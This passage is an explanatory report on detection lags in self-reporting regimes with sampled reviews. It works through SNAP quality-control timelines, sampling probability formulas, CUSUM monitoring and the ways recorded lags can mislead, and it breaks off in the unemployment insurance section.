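# How quickly regulators detect non-compliance under self-reporting with sampled reviews

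## How self-reporting with sampled review works, and when a violation counts as detected

In a self-reporting regime, the regulated party supplies the facts that the regulator uses to judge its eligibility or compliance. A family applying for food benefits states its income, a factory states what it discharges into a river, and a taxpayer states what he earned. The regulator accepts most of these reports as filed and fully checks a few, chosen at random or because something about them looks risky, in what is called a sampled review. Governments run benefit, tax, environmental and nuclear programmes this way, and rules under which AI developers report their computing power or incidents also depend on what the developers choose to state.

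Nobody checks most reports when they arrive, so a violation can continue for months or years before the regulator learns of it. The detection lag is the time from the start of the violation (its onset) until the regulator learns of it.

### Who draws the sample, and what a review consists of

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid programme, is a useful example because federal regulations set out its process almost step by step. Households report their income, members and expenses to a state agency, which sets the benefit. eCFR's *Performance Reporting System*, the part of the online federal code that governs the reviews, requires the state to draw a random sample every month from the households that received benefits. The state usually picks a random starting point and then takes cases at a fixed interval, such as every tenth or hundredth. It may not replace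 a difficult case with an easier one, and the reviewer must have had no part in the original decision.

The reviewer reads the case file, interviews the household in person, and contacts employers, banks or other third parties when the household's own documents are insufficient. The reviewer then compares the household's verified circumstances on one day of the sample month, the review date, with the benefit the state had authorised as of that day. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, states review about 50,000 cases a year and federal staff re-review a sample of about half of them.

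The sample is meant to estimate a state's error rate. A few thousand cases are enough for that in a state of any size, but far too few to find most of the households with errors. A state with 60,000 or more households must review at least 2,400 cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute its error rate on grounds of sample size. Neither minimum rises as the caseload grows above 60,000 households, so the sampling fraction, which is the share of households reviewed in a year, falls. At 2,400 reviews, it is about one in a hundred in a state with 240,000 households and about one in a thousand in a state with 2.4 million.

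### Why regulators accept reports unchecked

Regulators use self-reporting with sampled review partly to save money, since a review of the SNAP kind takes hours of skilled work. The regulated party also often has the facts already, or can get them more cheaply than an outsider can. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas operations for possible leaks and then interpret several million pieces of data. An outside inspector would have to duplicate that system.

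Speed matters at least as much in benefit programmes. SNAP rules let a state pay an urgent case first and verify income or household membership later. The pandemic showed how much this can cost on a large scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* puts fraudulent relief payments at more than $300 billion and notes that a number of agencies lacked effective controls before and after payment when the aid began.

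In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) also make an economic argument that self-reporting saves enforcement effort without weakening deterrence. In their model, a person who has done something harmful can admit it or keep quiet. If he admits it, he pays a fixed sanction *r* and nobody examines him. If he keeps quiet, the regulator examines him with probability *p* and, on finding the violation, imposes a heavier sanction *s*. He will admit it as long as *r* is no larger than *ps*, the expected penalty for silence, so the regulator sets *r* equal to *ps*.

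In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 100 spill something. The regulator examines 10% of firms at $2,000 each and fines a firm $50,000 for a hidden spill, so a spill costs a firm $5,000 on average. Without self-reporting, the regulator examines 100 firms and spends $200,000. If it offers a flat $5,000 charge to firms that report their spills, all 100 report, and it examines 10% of the remaining 900 for $180,000, saving $20,000. Firms have no more reason to spill than before, because a spill still costs $5,000 on average.

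For each firm that confesses, the regulator saves *p* times the cost of an examination, or $200 in this example, so the saving shrinks as the sampling fraction falls. Kaplow and Shavell also allow for the cost of collecting each payment, which the regulator now bears for every violator instead of one in ten. A collection cost above about $222 per payment would wipe out the saving here, and if the regulator examined only 1% of firms, the limit would be about $20. Examinations that miss violations also weaken the threat. Review sensitivity is the chance that a review finds a violation that is present in the case reviewed. At 60% sensitivity, a spiller who stays silent pays only $3,000 on average, so the charge for reporting has to fall to match.

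Benefit claims fit this model badly in one respect, because a claimant who reports a new job loses some benefit but pays no sanction. Suppose she gains $150 a month by staying silent, and the regulator takes back the same $150 if it catches her. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of review, she can expect to be much better off staying silent. To deter a purely calculating claimant through sampled review alone, the regulator would have to take about a hundred times what she gained. Many people presumably report for other reasons, and other checks raise the odds of detection, but sampled review adds little deterrence when so few claims are reviewed.

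Kaplow and Shavell did not expect everyone to report. The discount for confessing may be too small, people may misjudge the odds of detection or not know that they have broken a rule, and some know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The violations that firms do report can be unrepresentative. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduced fines for firms that disclosed a violation within 21 days of discovering it and corrected it within 60. Pfaff and colleagues found that reporting and record-keeping violations made up 91.5% of these disclosures, compared with 17.0% of the EPA's ordinary cases. Part of that gap arose because the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Even so, a regulator that used only self-reported violations to judge its speed would mostly be measuring how quickly it learned of reporting and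 record-keeping violations.

The cost saving also does not guarantee better compliance. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, show that compliance may fall when a regulator introduces self-reporting and sets its audits to maximise welfare. Whether it falls depends on how concentrated the market is and whether audits cost more at larger firms.

Time plays little part in any of this. Kaplow and Shavell note in a footnote that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. That point matters most for the detection lag, because a party that reports promptly has a lag of days, while the lag for a party that keeps quiet depends on the reviews and other checks.

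### One claimant's timeline

Suppose a claimant named Ruth receives a monthly food benefit, starts a warehouse job on 3 March, and does not report it by the 13 March deadline.

| Date | Event | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Onset: the deadline for reporting the job has passed | 0 |
| 1 April | The state makes its first payment that is too high | 18 |
| 5 September | The state draws Ruth's case for that month's sample | 175 |
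| 12 November | The reviewer confirms the job with her employer and records a finding | 243 |
| 15 January | The state demands repayment | 307 |
| 30 June | The federal agency publishes the error rate for the year | 473 |

Ruth's detection lag is 243 days. The first 175 pass before her case is selected, and the other 68, from selection to finding, are the review lag. Faster reviewers can shorten the review lag, but only a larger or more frequent sample, or some other kind of check, can shorten the wait before it. The overpayments continue after the finding until a caseworker changes the benefit.

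Ruth started the job on 3 March, but she broke no rule until the reporting deadline passed. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*, a briefing on these reviews, warns that a change in a household's life after a correct decision can still count against the state's error rate, but under the eCFR text, reviewers disregard a change that, as of the review date, the household had not reported and did not yet have to report. If Ruth had started work in the last days of August, a reviewer checking her case as of 1 September would have found the job but recorded no error.

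Ruth's lag is 68, 225, 243, 307 or 473 days, depending on the start and end dates used. The 225-day count runs from the first wrong payment to the finding. To interpret any quoted lag, readers need to know its start date, its end date and which cases it covers. The EPA's 21 days, for instance, run from the firm's discovery of the violation, which may come years after the violation began.

People most easily forget to specify which cases a detection lag covers. Ruth has a lag on record because the state happened to draw her name. Where the state reviews one household in a hundred each year, most claimants with the same unreported job have no finding and so no lag to measure. An average over completed findings leaves them out, so it will usually be shorter than the true average.

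### Three events that all go by the name of detection

The state found Ruth on 12 November. This is case detection, the discovery of a particular violator, and it is the only kind of detection that lets anyone stop her overpayments or recover the money.

But the state may have known for a long time that claimants sometimes hide jobs. If a reviewer found one such case in the January sample, the state learned that this kind of violation exists before Ruth started work. One case is enough to show that. Reviewers find one early when the violation is common, but finding it doesn't help locate the other violators.

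Learning that violations have become more frequent takes longer, because it requires comparing an error-rate estimate, calculated for the whole programme from the sampled cases, with an earlier one. In Ruth's case the new estimate arrives on day 473. Even then, every such estimate has a margin of error, and sampling variation may explain some of the change from one year to the next, as *Improper Payments* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, points out in its April 2026 comparison of federal programmes.

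SNAP reviews exist mainly to estimate error rates across the caseload. The regulations (eCFR) list their objectives as measuring the validity of the caseload, determining error rates, providing information for corrective action and setting the liability of states whose error rates are too high. Reviewers must also report any errors they find in individual cases, so the reviews detect some of these too. APHSA (2026), the association of state human-services agencies, describes the reviews as oversight that takes place after payment. It lists data matching, which compares reports with records held by employers or other agencies, among the checks made at application and while a household is receiving benefits.

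The absence of a finding is weak evidence of compliance under any of the three senses of detection. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, observes that "compliant" is almost always the default label and means only that the agency has not shown a violation. He cites a 1979 federal estimate that only 3% of the sources classed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits actually were. Another early study in his survey estimated that 65% of industrial sources violated air-pollution limits, but that sources were in violation only 11% of the time. An inspector who arrives on a random day will miss most such intermittent violations, however good the inspection.

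### Honest error, fraud and missing paperwork

Suppose the reviewer finds that the state paid Ruth too much. She may have forgotten the deadline or hidden the job, or she may have sent the form in time and the state lost it. SNAP reviewers record whether the agency or the participant caused the discrepancy, which separates the lost form from the other two explanations. Distinguishing forgetting from hiding takes a fraud investigation and evidence of intent. USDA says improper payments in SNAP usually result from unintentional mistakes.

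US law puts all of these under one heading. An improper payment is one that should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount, whether or not there was fraud, and agencies must add to their estimates any payment that they cannot judge because documents are missing. The GAO total for fiscal year 2025, about $186 billion, breaks down as follows:

| Type of payment | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
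| Overpayments | 153.1 |
| Unknown: the agency could not tell whether the payment was proper | 14.3 |
| Underpayments | 10.0 |
| Technically improper: money the recipient was due, but the payment broke a procedural rule | 8.4 |

Missing paperwork can raise the error rate in one programme but not in another. In Medicaid, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, insufficient documentation accounted for 77.17% of improper payments, according to the *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that oversees the programme. SNAP reviewers collect the evidence afresh and do not count insufficient documentation in the file as a payment error in itself.

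CMS says its improper payment rate does not measure fraud, and offers this as reassurance because most missing documents do not indicate fraud. In *Why CMS's Improper Payment Rate Can't Be Trusted*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, Medrano and Blase (2026) use much the same point as a criticism. They argue that states citing a low Medicaid error rate as proof of little fraud are relying on reviews that were not designed to find it. Both points are correct but incomplete. Missing documents push the rate above the level of fraud and successful concealment pulls it below, so the rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on fraud. In SNAP, the gap between the error rate and fraud is wider because states exclude households already under investigation for intentional violations from the sample.

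The federal totals suggest that concealment matters a good deal. Using data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, GAO estimated annual fraud losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion, including undetected fraud. Reported improper payments in those years ranged from about $151 billion to $281 billion. GAO notes elsewhere that every fraudulent payment is by definition improper, yet most of the fraud range is above even the highest reported total. Programmes that publish no estimate account for some of the difference, and losses other than payments may too, but reviews that miss well-hidden fraud would produce the same pattern. If Ruth's employer pays her in cash and keeps no record, the interview and bank statements may not reveal the income, and the reviewer will then record her case as correct.

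## Calculating the delay from the size of the sample

The state selected Ruth's case for review 175 days after she broke the reporting rule. Most violators in a large programme wait far longer, and many are never selected. The expected delay depends mainly on the sampling fraction and the review sensitivity, and takes only a few lines of probability to calculate.

### The wait for a violation that lasts

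Suppose a regulator reviews a new random sample of firms each period. If it samples a fraction *f* of firms and its reviews detect a violation with probability *d* (the review sensitivity), its chance of finding a particular violator in that period is *q* = *f* × *d*. For example, if it reviews 10% of firms a year and its reviews find 60% of violations, *q* is 6% a year.

A violator goes undetected for one period with probability 1 − *q*, for two periods with probability (1 − *q*)², and for *D* periods with probability (1 − *q*)^*D*. The chance of detection within *D* periods is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*D*.

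The mean wait, *W*, includes at least one period. With probability 1 − *q*, the regulator finds nothing in that period, and the mean remaining wait is again *W*. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*q*, or 16.7 years for the firms above. The median wait is about 0.69/*q* when *q* is small, or a little over 11 years here. The mean is longer because a few violators go undetected for decades.

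A review that takes *R* periods increases the mean detection lag to 1/*q* + *R* and lowers the chance of detection within *D* periods to 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*D* − *R*). A regulator may have a detection deadline, the longest lag it will accept. If the deadline is 60 days and a review takes 68, the regulator will miss it even if it reviews every case.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same formula to yearly audits of a company's data controls. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those he inspects, has a 32% chance of catching a given deficient control in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. They conclude that the frequency of audits matters less than the detection rate within each one. The formula gives little support for this, because an auditor who spots only 40% of the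 deficiencies but does six audits still has a 64.9% chance. Their argument about cost is better, since they expect automated checks to raise the share of deficiencies spotted at almost no extra cost.

The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the violation, which is often too optimistic. If the auditor overlooks the same 20% of deficiencies every time, the chance of detection over three audits is 62.7%, and more audits can never raise it above 80%. A second interview would probably miss Ruth's cash wages for the same reason the first did. When some violations are much harder to detect than others, 1/*q* understates the mean wait.

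### Finding one household

Each state samples about 1,000 SNAP cases a year on average, according to the National Governors Association. If Ruth's state samples 1,000 of its 400,000 SNAP households each year, and its reviews never miss anything, it has a 0.25% chance of selecting her in a given year. The mean wait is then 400 years and the median is 277. The chance of finding her within ten years is about 2.5%.

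Because 400 years is far longer than anyone draws food benefits, reviewers will almost certainly never check Ruth's case. If she hides the job for two years and then leaves the programme, she has a 0.5% chance of a review in that time.

The formula can also be used to calculate the sample size needed to meet a deadline. To have a 90% chance of finding Ruth within twelve monthly draws, the state would need a *q* of about 17.5% a month. It would have to increase its monthly reviews from 83 to about 70,000.

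### Finding at least one violator

If 5% of the 400,000 households are in breach, the year's 1,000 reviews will find about 50 of the 20,000 violators, and the first is likely to be found within weeks. When a share *v* of cases is in violation and a review of such a case detects the violation with probability *d*, each random review has a chance *v* × *d* of finding one. The probability that *n* reviews find at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *v* × *d*)^*n*. With *v* at 5% and perfect reviews (*d* = 1), this probability reaches 95% at 59 reviews.

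The number of reviews needed depends on how common the violation is, not on the size of the caseload, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. The same 59 reviews will do for 400,000 households or for 4 million. For 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately 3 divided by *v* × *d*, so a violation in 1% of cases takes about 300 reviews and one in 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Veterinary surveys use this calculation to decide how many animals to test. A less sensitive test requires a larger sample. *Prevalence and distribution of Taenia solium cysticercosis in naturally infected pigs* reports a survey of a tapeworm infection in Punjab. Carcass inspection finds only 38% of infected pigs, so the survey needed 393 pigs to have a 95% chance of detecting the disease at a prevalence of 2%. With a perfect test, it would have needed 149.

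Low sensitivity also weakens the conclusion a regulator can draw from finding nothing. If reviews catch every violation, 59 clean reviews let the regulator reasonably rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, in the sense that such a rate would have produced a finding at least 95% of the time. If reviews catch only 60% of violations, the same result rules out only rates above about 8.3%. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on surveillance for a disease of deer, draws a slightly stronger conclusion from a clean sample, that there is a 95% probability that the disease is below the chosen level. Strictly, that conclusion requires an estimate, made before sampling, of how common the disease was likely to be.

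The chance of finding some violator exceeds the chance of finding a particular one just as sharply in small collections. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that a 10% random sample has a probability above 0.99 of including at least one bad item when there are fifty, but only 0.10 when there is one.

The chance of detection also depends heavily on who controls the draw. Suppose a company holds 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must disclose a random 100. With one honest draw, there is a 35% chance that all ten bad items stay hidden. If the company can secretly draw five samples and show only the best one, the chance rises to 88%. The SNAP rule against swapping a difficult case for an easier one guards against a milder form of the same problem.

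### Noticing that the error rate has risen

Suppose the share of wrongly paid households in Ruth's state rises from 6% to 9%. The state will find errors both before and after the rise, so one more error doesn't show that the share has risen. The state has to decide whether it is finding more errors than chance would produce if the share were still 6%.

This takes two choices. The state might accept a 5% risk of raising the alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test), and want an 80% chance of raising it when the rate really has reached 9% (80% power). If *v*₀ is the old rate and *v*₁ the new one, the number of reviews it needs is

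*n* = [1.645 × √(*v*₀(1 − *v*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*v*₁(1 − *v*₁))]² ÷ (*v*₁ − *v*₀)²

The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 6% and 9%, the state needs about 443 reviews. These would contain about 27 errors on average at the old rate and about 40 at the new rate, so the state would raise the alarm at around 35 errors. At 83 reviews a month, gathering 443 reviews takes 5.3 months of cases, not counting any review lag.

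The required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 6% to 7% would take about 3,700 reviews, or more than three and a half years. The figure of 443 is also optimistic, because it applies only if the state knows the old rate exactly. If the state has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 950 reviews from before the rise and another 950 from after it, according to the standard two-group formula in Stevenson's *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021). Collecting the later group alone would take eleven and a half months.

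If reviews miss 40% of errors, the rise would appear to be from 3.6% to 5.4%, which is harder to distinguish from chance. The table compares all three tasks at 1,000 reviews a year.

| Task | Reviews find every violation | Reviews find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Find one particular violator among 400,000 households (mean wait) | 400 years | 667 years |
| Find at least one violator when 5% of cases are in breach (95% chance) | 59 reviews, about 3 weeks | 99 reviews, about 5 weeks |
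| Notice a rise from 6% to 9% (80% chance) | 443 reviews, 5.3 months | 761 reviews, 9.2 months |

A review lag of 68 days, like Ruth's, is negligible compared with 400 years. But it adds over two months to the 5.3, and is about three times as long as the three weeks of sampling needed to find at least one violator. A regulator that only wants to learn early about a new kind of violation therefore gains most from faster reviews, while one that wants to catch particular violators needs far more reviews or another method.

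Changes in sensitivity can be more troublesome than low sensitivity. If better training raises sensitivity from 60% to 90% while the true error rate stays at 6%, the measured rate rises from 3.6% to 5.4%, the same increase that would appear if sensitivity stayed at 60% and the true rate rose to 9%. If sensitivity falls from 60% to 40% while the true rate rises from 6% to 9%, the measured rate stays at 3.6%.

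### Running tallies

Waiting for the annual figure also dilutes any change that began partway through the year. If the rate goes from 6% to 9% on 1 July, the figure for the calendar year will be about 7.5%. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) make the similar point that grouping surgeons' results over time can delay the discovery that performance has changed.

The alternative is to update a running tally after every review. The most common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives the version for yes-or-no results. The tally starts at zero. After each review, the regulator adds 1 if the case was wrong and 0 if it was right, subtracts a fixed amount *k*, and resets the tally to zero if it has gone negative. It raises the alarm when the tally passes a set level. The amount *k* lies between the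 old and new error rates:

*k* = ln[(1 − *v*₀) ÷ (1 − *v*₁)] ÷ ln[*v*₁(1 − *v*₀) ÷ (*v*₀(1 − *v*₁))]

For a rise from 6% to 9%, *k* is about 0.074. Each error raises the tally by 0.926 and each correct case lowers it by 0.074, so it takes between 12 and 13 correct cases to cancel one error. At the old rate, the tally tends to drift down to zero and stay near it. At the new rate, it climbs by an average of 0.016 per review. Without the reset at zero, a long run of good results would push the tally well below zero, and later errors would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed them.

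The alarm level sets the balance between speed and false alarms. A lower level catches a real rise sooner but goes off more often by chance. A standard approximation gives these averages for Ruth's state at 1,000 reviews a year:

| Average time between false alarms | Average time to signal a rise from 6% to 9% |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 months |
| 5 years | 4.5 months |
| 20 years | 6.7 months |

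A 5% test on each complete year of reviews also gives a false alarm once in 20 years on average. If the rise is equally likely to begin at any time of year, the annual test would take about 11 months on average to detect it, compared with 6.7 months for the tally. The tally therefore detects the rise around four months sooner, with no extra reviews or false alarms. It does less well when the regulator has the old rate wrong, or when the real change is much smaller than the one used to set *k*.

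Most practical experience with CUSUM comes from hospitals. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used it to track newborns with low Apgar scores (a quick rating of a baby's condition) over a year of births. There were 27 such babies, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled the rise during the year. Because the analysis was retrospective, it could only suggest that staff might have prevented some of the later cases. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) found no earlier work applying the method to fraud in online rating networks.

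England has used a system of this kind nationally since 2007. It tracks deaths at every acute hospital trust (a hospital or group of hospitals) in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, and sends copies of its alerts to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, about 90 a year. The designers set the threshold at a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. With 154 trusts and 122 groups, that would allow about 19 false alarms a year if every trust treated patients in every group.

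The regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts that Cecil and colleagues examined closely. In 69% of those, the hospitals' own investigations found care that could be improved. This is encouraging, but a careful look at hospitals without an alert might also have found care that could be improved.

A tally does not shorten the delays that follow once it crosses its threshold. The median time from that crossing to a letter reaching the hospital was 15 weeks, and the regulator's cases stayed open for a median of 23 weeks after the letter. In a benefit programme, the tally also changes only when reviewers finish a case. If difficult cases take longest and contain the most errors, the tally will be too low until those reviews are finished.

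### Why recorded lags mislead

The formulas predict a lag from the design of the sample. Using the average lag of violators the regulator has caught instead can be badly misleading.

Violations among the 400,000 households can end by themselves when people leave the programme or lose the hidden job. If *c* is the yearly chance of this, the average lag among caught violators is 1/(*c* + *q* − *cq*). With *c* at 50% and *q* at 0.25%, the average is two years, even though the mean wait to catch a violation that never ends by itself is 400 years and the state catches only about one violator in 200. If the state reviewed ten times as many households, it would catch about one in 20, but the recorded average would fall only from 2.00 to 1.95 years, because it depends almost entirely on how long violations last.

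It can even improve while detection gets worse. In the invented example below, 100 violations begin in each of two years, of which 60 are simple and 40 are well concealed.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple violations found, out of 60 | 60, after 3 months each | 50, after 4 months each |
| Concealed violations found, out of 40 | 20, after 24 months each | 2, after 30 months each |
| Never found | 20 | 48 |
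| Average lag among those found | 8.25 months | 5 months |

The regulator took longer to detect violations and missed more of both kinds. Its recorded average detection delay still fell by more than three months, because it had almost stopped finding the concealed violations that used to raise the average.

Recent violations cause a similar error. A year after the Year 1 violations began, the regulator would have detected only the simple ones, and the average lag would have been 3 months. After another year, the average would have been 8.25 months. The latest violations will always look as if the regulator caught them quickly, because it has not yet detected the ones that take longer to find.

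Theoretical work on this bias has studied price-fixing cartels, which are also observed only when they are caught. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* models cartels that either collapse on their own or are discovered. If every cartel has the same chances of collapse and discovery, the average duration of discovered cartels is correct for all cartels. If some are easier to discover than others, the average is too short, because the easy ones end early and are over-represented. If some are more likely to collapse than others, the average is too long, because those cartels tend to collapse before anyone discovers them. In most of the paper's numerical trials the bias was under 20%, and the largest was about 37%.

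That is reassuring for estimating how long cartels last, but much less so for estimating how well the authorities find them. Earlier studies had used the durations of discovered cartels to estimate a yearly rate of about 15%, which many later writers took as the chance that the authorities catch a cartel in a given year. Harrington and Wei point out that it is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and admit that one of them had made the same mistake. Durations alone can't separate the chance of discovery from the chance of collapse, so the same records are compatible with almost every cartel escaping discovery or with almost none.

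Changes in the average are also hard to interpret. Harrington and Chang (2009) argue in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* that such changes can help show whether a new policy is reducing the number of cartels. But tougher enforcement may lengthen the average at first, because the weakest cartels break up at once, leaving the longer-lived ones to be discovered. The average falls only later, as deterrence takes hold.

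Even for violators who are caught, the recorded lag often understates the true delay. Investigators usually date a violation from the earliest evidence they can find, or from a date negotiated with the violator, and either is likely to be later than when the violation actually began.

A more reliable measure is the share of all violations beginning in a given year that the regulator finds within a fixed time, such as 12 months. In the invented example, this share falls from 60% to 50%, correctly showing that detection got worse. But calculating it requires a count of the violations nobody found. A random sample can help estimate how many violators remain undetected at a given time. If reviewers find 50 violators in 1,000 randomly chosen households, there are probably between 14,600 and 25,400 in a caseload of 400,000, plus any the reviews failed to recognise.

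## Measured lags in food aid, unemployment insurance and Medicaid

Several large US benefit programmes, including SNAP, unemployment insurance and Medicaid, already draw random samples of this kind and publish error estimates, because federal law requires an estimate from any programme with a high risk of improper payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the responsible agency must also publish a plan for reducing the errors and a target for each year, and it is out of compliance if the rate for any programme reaches 10%. The three programmes' deadlines and reporting periods are public, so anyone can calculate how old the evidence is when an estimate is published.

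Sampled cases are much older when the programme-wide rate comes out than when their individual reviews finish. The ages below start at the end of the week or month that the sampled payment covers. They exclude the time a violation had already lasted before the state drew the case, which was 175 days for Ruth.

### Food aid

The SNAP regulations (eCFR) give a state at least 115 days from the end of the sample month to finish a case and report the finding. For a household sampled in October, that period runs to 23 February. The reviewer usually judges the household's circumstances as of 1 October, so the report can come 145 days after the day it describes. USDA can allow more time for a difficult case. A state with many overdue cases may lose some of its federal administrative funding.

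USDA then has to re-review part of each state's sample, settle disputes and calculate the official rates. The timetable for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, was as follows:

| Step | Case sampled in October 2024 | Case sampled in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the sample month | 31 October 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
| State's ordinary deadline | 23 February 2025 | 23 January 2026 |
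| Deadline for re-reviews and disputes | 31 May 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| Deadline for announcing the rates | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Age of the case at the last deadline | 20 months | 9 months |

The state's review takes less than four of the October case's 20 months. The other 16 are spent waiting for the rest of the year's sample and for the federal checks. If every state halved its review time, the official rate would not come out sooner unless USDA also moved up the later deadlines.

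The federal checks improve the figure. USDA re-reviews at least 400 cases from a large state and at least 150 from the smallest, starting as the state's findings arrive. A state that disagrees with a federal finding has 20 days to ask for arbitration, minus one day for each day its own report was late. The arbitrator then has 20 days to decide.

USDA uses the re-reviewed cases to correct the average for the whole sample. For overpayments, the formula is

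*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

where *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in the re-reviewed cases, *x* is the average that the state found in those same cases, and *X* is the state's average across its full sample. The slope *b* is the amount by which the federal finding rises, on average, for each extra dollar the state found.

Suppose the state found an average overpayment of $14 in its full sample. In the cases that federal reviewers checked again, the state had found an average of $12 and the federal reviewers found $15. With *b* at 0.9, the corrected average is $14 + 0.9 × ($15 − $12) = $16.70. If the average benefit is $200, the state's overpayment rate rises from 7.0% to 8.4%. USDA corrects underpayments the same way and adds the two rates together.

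USDA also adjusts the rate of a state that finishes less than 98% of its required sample, by adding twice the unfinished share multiplied by the standard error of the estimate. The penalty is mild. If a state leaves 10% of its cases unfinished and the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, its overpayment rate rises by only 0.18 points. Suppose the finished cases had an error rate of 8% and the unfinished ones, being harder, would have shown 15%. A complete sample would have given 8.7%, but the adjusted figure is 8.18%. States have another reason to finish, because they must draw up a corrective action plan if 5% or more of the sample is incomplete.

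### What a state knows before June

States complain that their official rates come too late to act on. According to the National Governors Association, states get no warning when the federal rate differs from their own estimate, and first see the federal rate when USDA posts it in June.

That is a fair complaint about the official number, but a state has a good deal of information before it is released. The state has its own findings on every sampled household, normally within four months, and it receives the federal findings on individual cases, since it could not ask for arbitration without them. Provisional rates also circulate. *State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases* (2026), a table on the website of North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), lists states' own rates for fiscal year 2025 as of 2 February 2026, nearly five months before the official release. A later edition lists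 rates for fiscal year 2026 as of 4 August, with eight weeks of that year left. The ordinary deadline had by then passed only for cases from October to March, so the provisional rates could still change as states finished the later ones.

States may find this information harder to use than to get. The National Governors Association says USDA limits how far a state's reviewers can work with the staff who run its SNAP policy, which slows the response to the causes of errors. There is a good reason to keep them apart, because a state that measures its own error rate, and pays when the rate is high, has a motive to find fewer errors. But the regulations also call for states to analyse their findings continuously and fix the causes, which is difficult if the people who understand the findings can't discuss them freely.

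Formal corrective action plans can add further delay. States update them by 1 May and 1 November, so a problem that first comes to light with the June announcement may not enter a plan until November, when the October case is two years old.

### Paying for old errors

States have faced financial penalties for high error rates for years. Under the existing rules, a state becomes liable when, for the second year in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. It then owes 10% of its benefit spending in the second year, multiplied by the difference between its error rate and 6%. A state that issues $3 billion in benefits and has an 11% error rate would owe $15 million. USDA can require the state to spend up to half of that on better administration.

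Under a 2025 law, H.R. 1, many states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028, depending on their error rates for fiscal year 2025 or 2026. If the state in this example had to pay even 5% of its benefit bill, it would owe $150 million a year, ten times its liability under the existing formula.

APHSA (2026) counts ten states with 2025 rates below 6%, which will avoid the first year of cost sharing, and seven with rates above 13.33%, which get a later start. The other 36 may have to begin paying in October 2027. The total of 53 includes the District of Columbia and territories such as Guam. Because of the later start for the highest rates, a state at 13.2% could have to pay before a state at 13.4%.

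An error made in October 2024 could therefore affect what a state pays three years later. H.R. 1 became law near the end of fiscal year 2025, so the rates for that year mostly reflect how states ran the programme before they knew what an error would cost. USDA released those rates on 24 June 2026, leaving states 14 weeks to improve their 2026 figures before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. States can no longer change the payments that will determine their first bills, although the official 2026 rates are not due until June 2027.

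APHSA, whose members are the state agencies facing these bills, wants Congress to postpone cost sharing until fiscal year 2030. In its survey of 39 states, four said they might have to pause or leave SNAP if they could not absorb the cost. A delay would let Congress base the first bills on payments states made after the law passed. It would also give states less reason to improve in the meantime.

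Sampling error matters more when so much money depends on a cut-off. The National Governors Association reports that states doubt whether 1,000 cases can represent a whole caseload. A random sample of that size is representative, but it gives only a rough estimate. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 7% would have about a one-in-ten chance of measuring below 6%, and a state with a true rate of 5% would have about a one-in-fifteen chance of measuring above 6%.

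The real odds of a state landing on the wrong side of a threshold are probably higher, because the official rate is based on dollars. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) notes that a few large errors can shift a state's result. The rate also excludes discrepancies within a tolerance of $58 a month, so a household that receives $40 too much every month does not raise it.

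### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays weekly benefits to people who have lost their jobs, based on what they report about their work, earnings and job search. States check a sample of these payments through a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM). Each week, every state draws a random sample of the payments it made from Sunday to Saturday, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. The ten states with the smallest workloads review 360 paid claims a year, and the rest review 480, or about nine a week. The Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* page puts the national total at about 24,000 a year.

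The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes how an investigator reconstructs a sampled claim from scratch, verifying the claimant's past wages, why the job ended, and whether the claimant was available for work and looking for it in the sampled week. Investigators contact employers and other third parties, and since 2008 they have had to compare each sampled claim with a national directory of new hires.

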